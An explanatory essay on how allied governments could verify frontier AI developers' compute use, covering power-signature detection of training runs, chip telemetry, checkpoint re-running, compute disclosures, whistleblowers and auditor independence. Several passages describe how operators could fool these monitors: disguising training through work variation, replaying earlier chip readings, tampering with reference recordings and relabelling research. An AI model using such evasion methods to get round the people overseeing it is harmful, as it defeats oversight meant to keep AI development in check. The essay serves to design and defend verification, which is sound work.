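The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, but training produces a more regular pattern of power use. Thousands of chips calculate at full power, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. When a model is only answering questions, requests arrive at irregular times and the pattern is less distinct.

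Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for a whole site could detect this rhythm. Their program uses a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, while wrongly flagging 1% of other work. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

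The team then tried eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program. The strongest form of this variation hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this method also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

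These results come from simulated power readings, and other work with a similar power pattern also sets off the alarm. Even at the simulated false-alarm rate, meters at 50 sites, each giving one result a day, would together raise about 18 false alarms a year, which an alliance could investigate.

Sensors closer to the chips can detect more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told apart training, ordinary AI use and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

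They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the classifier caught at least 99% of training in every case but one. The exception was a method that adjusts only a small part of the model and hides the brief updates among ordinary requests. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

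Chips also report their own power use and temperature, and inspectors could use these readings without installing a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on more than 100 hours of such readings. Gargiulo and Kulp report that it was about 98% accurate overall, but only 43% accurate on the disguise that was hardest to detect. They also warn that an operator controls the software that reads the chip, so it could replay earlier readings from permitted work while the chips train a forbidden model.

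A verifier can also record a chip's current during permitted work and raise an alarm whenever the signal looks different, without having to guess in advance how forbidden work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

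At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. As with location checks, inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

An operator could tamper with the recordings of permitted work that the monitor uses as a reference. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into half an hour of these recordings could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. Testing the monitor with a known training run would not expose the tampering, because the monitor would still flag undisguised training. The verifying ally would have to control what runs during the recording, so it would need access to the machines at least once, even if the sensor later works on its own.

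Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, so power readings may reveal more than they seem to. A slow meter for a whole site should therefore be easier for a company to accept than a fast probe on each chip. Engineers can already fit site meters to existing buildings, but the evidence for them comes from simulations, while the evidence for fast probes comes from real chips tested one at a time.

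Baker and colleagues' other outside device is a network tap, which copies the data that chips send one another and checks whether those data match the declared work. Training a large model without this traffic would be hard, so a tap could show in detail what a cluster is computing. It would also expose the company's most valuable secrets unless a sealed computer did the analysis and released only the verdict, as an information barrier does. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could add some taps to existing hardware but that the strongest ones would need redesigned equipment.

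### Re-running samples and reading the chips' records

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It commits in advance to the full list of checkpoints, data and code, so that it cannot change them later. The verifier picks a few stretches at random, reruns each from its first checkpoint on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

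As with serial numbers on chips, a random sample of 60 stretches of a training run gives about a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 5% of the run. If the run has 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 of them uses 0.6% of the original compute. A verifier could also reproduce answers that a model gave to customers to confirm that the declared model was in use, and the same calculation applies.

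Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier must allow small differences, and a developer could try to hide changes within them. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool partial re-runs. Re-running also requires access to the model, data and code, so it reveals more than any other method unless it happens inside a computer cluster that both sides have secured. It confirms how the developer made a model but cannot show that the developer made no others.

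Comparing the total compute a developer declares with the total implied by its power records can help reveal undeclared work. If the declared work needs 60 million chip-hours and the power records imply 72 million, the developer needs to explain the other 12 million. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing is consistent with a power record. Calculations like this depend on knowing how efficiently the chips were working, because an honest developer using chips inefficiently can draw as much power as one that uses them efficiently and hides some of the work.

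Records made by the chips themselves could leave the least doubt about what was run. Baker and colleagues suggest building on two existing features, confidential computing and secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Each chip would then keep a log of its work that could be analyzed privately. Baker and colleagues also warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and say states might have to replace insecure chips. An ally checking an American company this way would usually be relying on American chips.

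### Asking the people who know

Staff know things that meters cannot measure, such as why a team ordered more chips than its project needed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews require little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available layers of verification. The success of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

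Suppose each person in a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so is about 64% with 50 people and 18% with 10. Relying on insiders to report secret projects therefore becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because the projects need fewer people.

Interviews can cover subjects that a company would rather not put in writing, so the two sides have to agree on the scope. Whistleblowers need legal protection in the country where they work, and an ally cannot provide that alone. An American engineer who reported a trade secret to a British official might break an employment contract or American law, unless the two governments had set up a channel for such reports in advance.

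National intelligence agencies could look for the same evidence without asking the other government. Baker and colleagues describe this layer as more adversarial and harder for third parties to verify. Of the six layers, it is also the most likely to damage an alliance if the other government finds out.

### What is possible now and after five years

Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort.

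| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
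| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the table concern misuse, because a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk in how the other side uses them. For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose simple devices made only for verification, and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Each side would send encrypted information to the neutral centre, which would run only programs both had approved and release only the agreed result.

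These judgements hold up under pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties might cover secret military uses. Few commitments among allies would have to be checked under all of these conditions, so the table probably understates what allies could check. But AI could change a lot in five years, and the forecast assumes that governments make the effort.

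### Disclosing how a company uses its chips

A November 2026 proposal could start sooner because it relies mainly on companies' own records. It grew out of a debate about slowing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to do in September so that safety measures could catch up. A company that slowed down would want proof that its competitors had too.

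*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need to confirm that the computing they can see matches the reported division, and that there is no computing they cannot see. Lifland points out that many rules that don't explicitly limit compute also need the second check. For example, a company could promise to monitor its AI agents and then turn the monitors off on chips the auditors cannot see.

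*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the number of hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. For jobs serving customers, it would include which model answered and whether the company later used the exchange for training.

Because some chips are much faster than others, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It would publish the conversion rates, since a company that undervalued its fastest chips could make its research look smaller. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories. The proposal includes example reports from before and after a company decides to slow down.

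| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish such a report every two weeks, along with an estimate of its error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen want the reports to move to a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would have good reason to check it internally first.

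An independent auditor then verifies the report. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not hold up if companies were under pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate, as the system does not yet exist. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

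If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, it matters a lot when the limit is low. The blog version discusses a 15% cap on research that improves capabilities. A company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Even with an error of that size, an ally could still distinguish 15% from 64%.

The categories are another weak point because a company might relabel its work to avoid the limit, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little, and would ignore activities that use hardly any compute. Customer privacy is also a problem because some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the log would show that computing took place but not what it was for.

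Outsiders can already compare such reports with the estimates described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which cover how much compute five leading developers use, including capacity they rent from others. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how it divides its compute and said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

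### How much a gap could hide

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. In 30 days they supply 72 million chip-hours. The logs and the power records together account for 66 million, which leaves 6 million unexplained. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the missing hours could supply

6,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

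This is just below the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The missing hours could therefore supply about a twelfth of 10²⁶ operations in a month, and a larger share of the training for any model that needed fewer.

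The table applies the same assumptions to other gaps.

| Unexplained computing | Operations per month | Months to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 |
| An undeclared site with 10,000 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 |
| A 6% error for a company with 1 million chips | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |

With a fixed percentage error, more computing can go undetected as companies grow. For the largest companies, auditors would have to reduce the error well below 6% or search the unexplained hours for the rhythm of a large training run. A cheat who used the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested would also waste much of the hidden computing time, so the 9 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve about as much as 2.4 to 4.5 × 10²⁴ used openly.

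An unexplained gap in the accounts does not prove that a secret training run took place, because chips fail, jobs crash and clocks fall out of sync. An ally would learn more by asking for the same accounts each month and checking whether the gap grew, or whether it appeared shortly before an unexpectedly good model.

### Designs for allies

Several proposals are designed for allies rather than rivals. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together in a partnership of governments and companies. Members with staff inside the project would see its training runs directly. Harack and colleagues' finding that states can already verify pooled projects supports this idea, because jointly run institutions usually show their members how they use money and equipment.

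A joint project would not reveal what a member's private companies were doing elsewhere. It would also give the country with the most chips the most influence. If American officials could decide when their partners saw the results, as they did for a few weeks in 2026, the partners would have paid for a project without guaranteed access to it.

Belfield has also proposed that states share information while a model is in training. A developer might tell allied governments when a large run starts and how much compute it expects to use, then report test results each time the run passes an agreed number of operations. An ally could compare these reports with power records without seeing the model's weights. The ally would also have months to prepare its own tests, rather than the few weeks before a release.

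Governments could also assign the checking to an ally that has no leading AI company. The Lowy Institute, a research centre in Sydney, has made this case for Australia. An Australian inspector who saw an American company's training methods would have no leading Australian company to pass them to. Australia has staff with Five Eyes clearances and experience of testing models in the Network. It could host the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, and re-run samples of declared work for several governments at once.

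Australia is less neutral in other ways. It depends on the United States for its defence and much of its intelligence, so it might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about an American company. A panel with members from several countries would be harder for any one government to pressure, but each additional member would see more secrets. The companies might accept an Australian verifier more readily if it checked only the compute accounts and left model testing to others.

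Allies may not need to build a new inspectorate. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

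An allied government could ask for the auditors' conclusions, or ask the auditors to check the companies' compute accounts as well. That would spare companies a separate audit for each country. It would work best if the allies helped to write the standards, since auditors check only what the standards require. The six companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which rent data centres to other developers, so an ally would still need records from cloud providers to confirm the compute total.

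These proposals can build on some experience. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that from August to October, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which no outsider could have established from the models alone.

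### What allies could leave out

The most expensive proposals are designed to guard against a state that helps its companies cheat. A treaty between the United States and China might need inspectors living at data centres, tamper-resistant cameras, chips whose manufacture both sides had checked, and switches that could shut the machines down. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing. Allies would rarely have reason to demand these measures from each other, and letting one ally shut down another's data centres would probably harm the alliance more than the violation it was meant to stop.

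Allies could also avoid spying on one another's data centres and skip most of the search for hidden sites. If both governments require companies to declare their chips and share the sales records, each can investigate its own territory and report what it finds. Occasional joint visits would test whether those investigations were reliable.

Allies would still need complete declarations, random samples of declared work and protection for whistleblowers. A friendly government can be honest and still pass on a company's false account, as Japan and Norway did with the propeller machines. Allies would also need strong protection for commercial secrets. A verifier would still have to test its own sensors, because an operator can corrupt a reference recording without its government's help.

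The choice also depends on who is inspecting whom. The United States could check data centres in the Gulf with chips and software that American companies supply. A European government checking an American company would have more reason to prefer its own meter, outside the building's control system, to a record from the chip.

### Small runs, leaked secrets and captured auditors

The most serious technical objection is that checks based on compute will miss small training runs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some training methods add more ability than others for the same compute. Training a model to reason, which happens after the main run, probably adds an unusually large amount. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in abilities. A rule that covers only runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss most of Anthropic's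 2026 models.

Checks on a company's total use of compute would require it to account for every chip-hour, even if it divided its training into 20 smaller runs. Cloud providers may also be able to spot customers who divide their work to avoid a rule, as Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

This reply is weaker against someone outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an alliance that audited only those companies would probably miss most of it. The alliance could extend the reporting duty to firms that rent out chips, but each extension would cover more businesses with no interest in frontier AI. It cannot expect to find every group that trains a capable model on a few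 thousand chips.

Companies worry more about their secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers have to take METR's word for how strongly the evidence supported its conclusions, just as Canada has to take Britain's word about a secret source.

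METR kept the right to say whether a finding depended on removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An ally could ask for the same right. It could also send a few cleared officials to read the full evidence without taking copies. Accounts of compute should be easier to share, because an auditor can publish a percentage without revealing a training method. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but not essential, so a company could also give the figures to allied governments in confidence. Re-running samples of a training run is much riskier, and companies would have reason to refuse until the secure computers existed.

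Auditors may also grow too close to the companies they check. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked a report could withhold these from METR in the future. Commercial auditors have a more familiar conflict of interest, since the companies they examine pay them.

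Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of one proposal for auditing frontier AI, lists some ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose conflicts of interest, limit their financial dependence on any one client, and wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a client. Governments could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that the company could not dismiss the auditor.

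In an alliance, a second country can also check the auditor. Suppose a company's auditor accepted 300 projects as safety research, but one in ten was actually meant to make the models more capable. If a second auditor appointed by an ally examined 30 of the 300 at random, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the misclassified projects.
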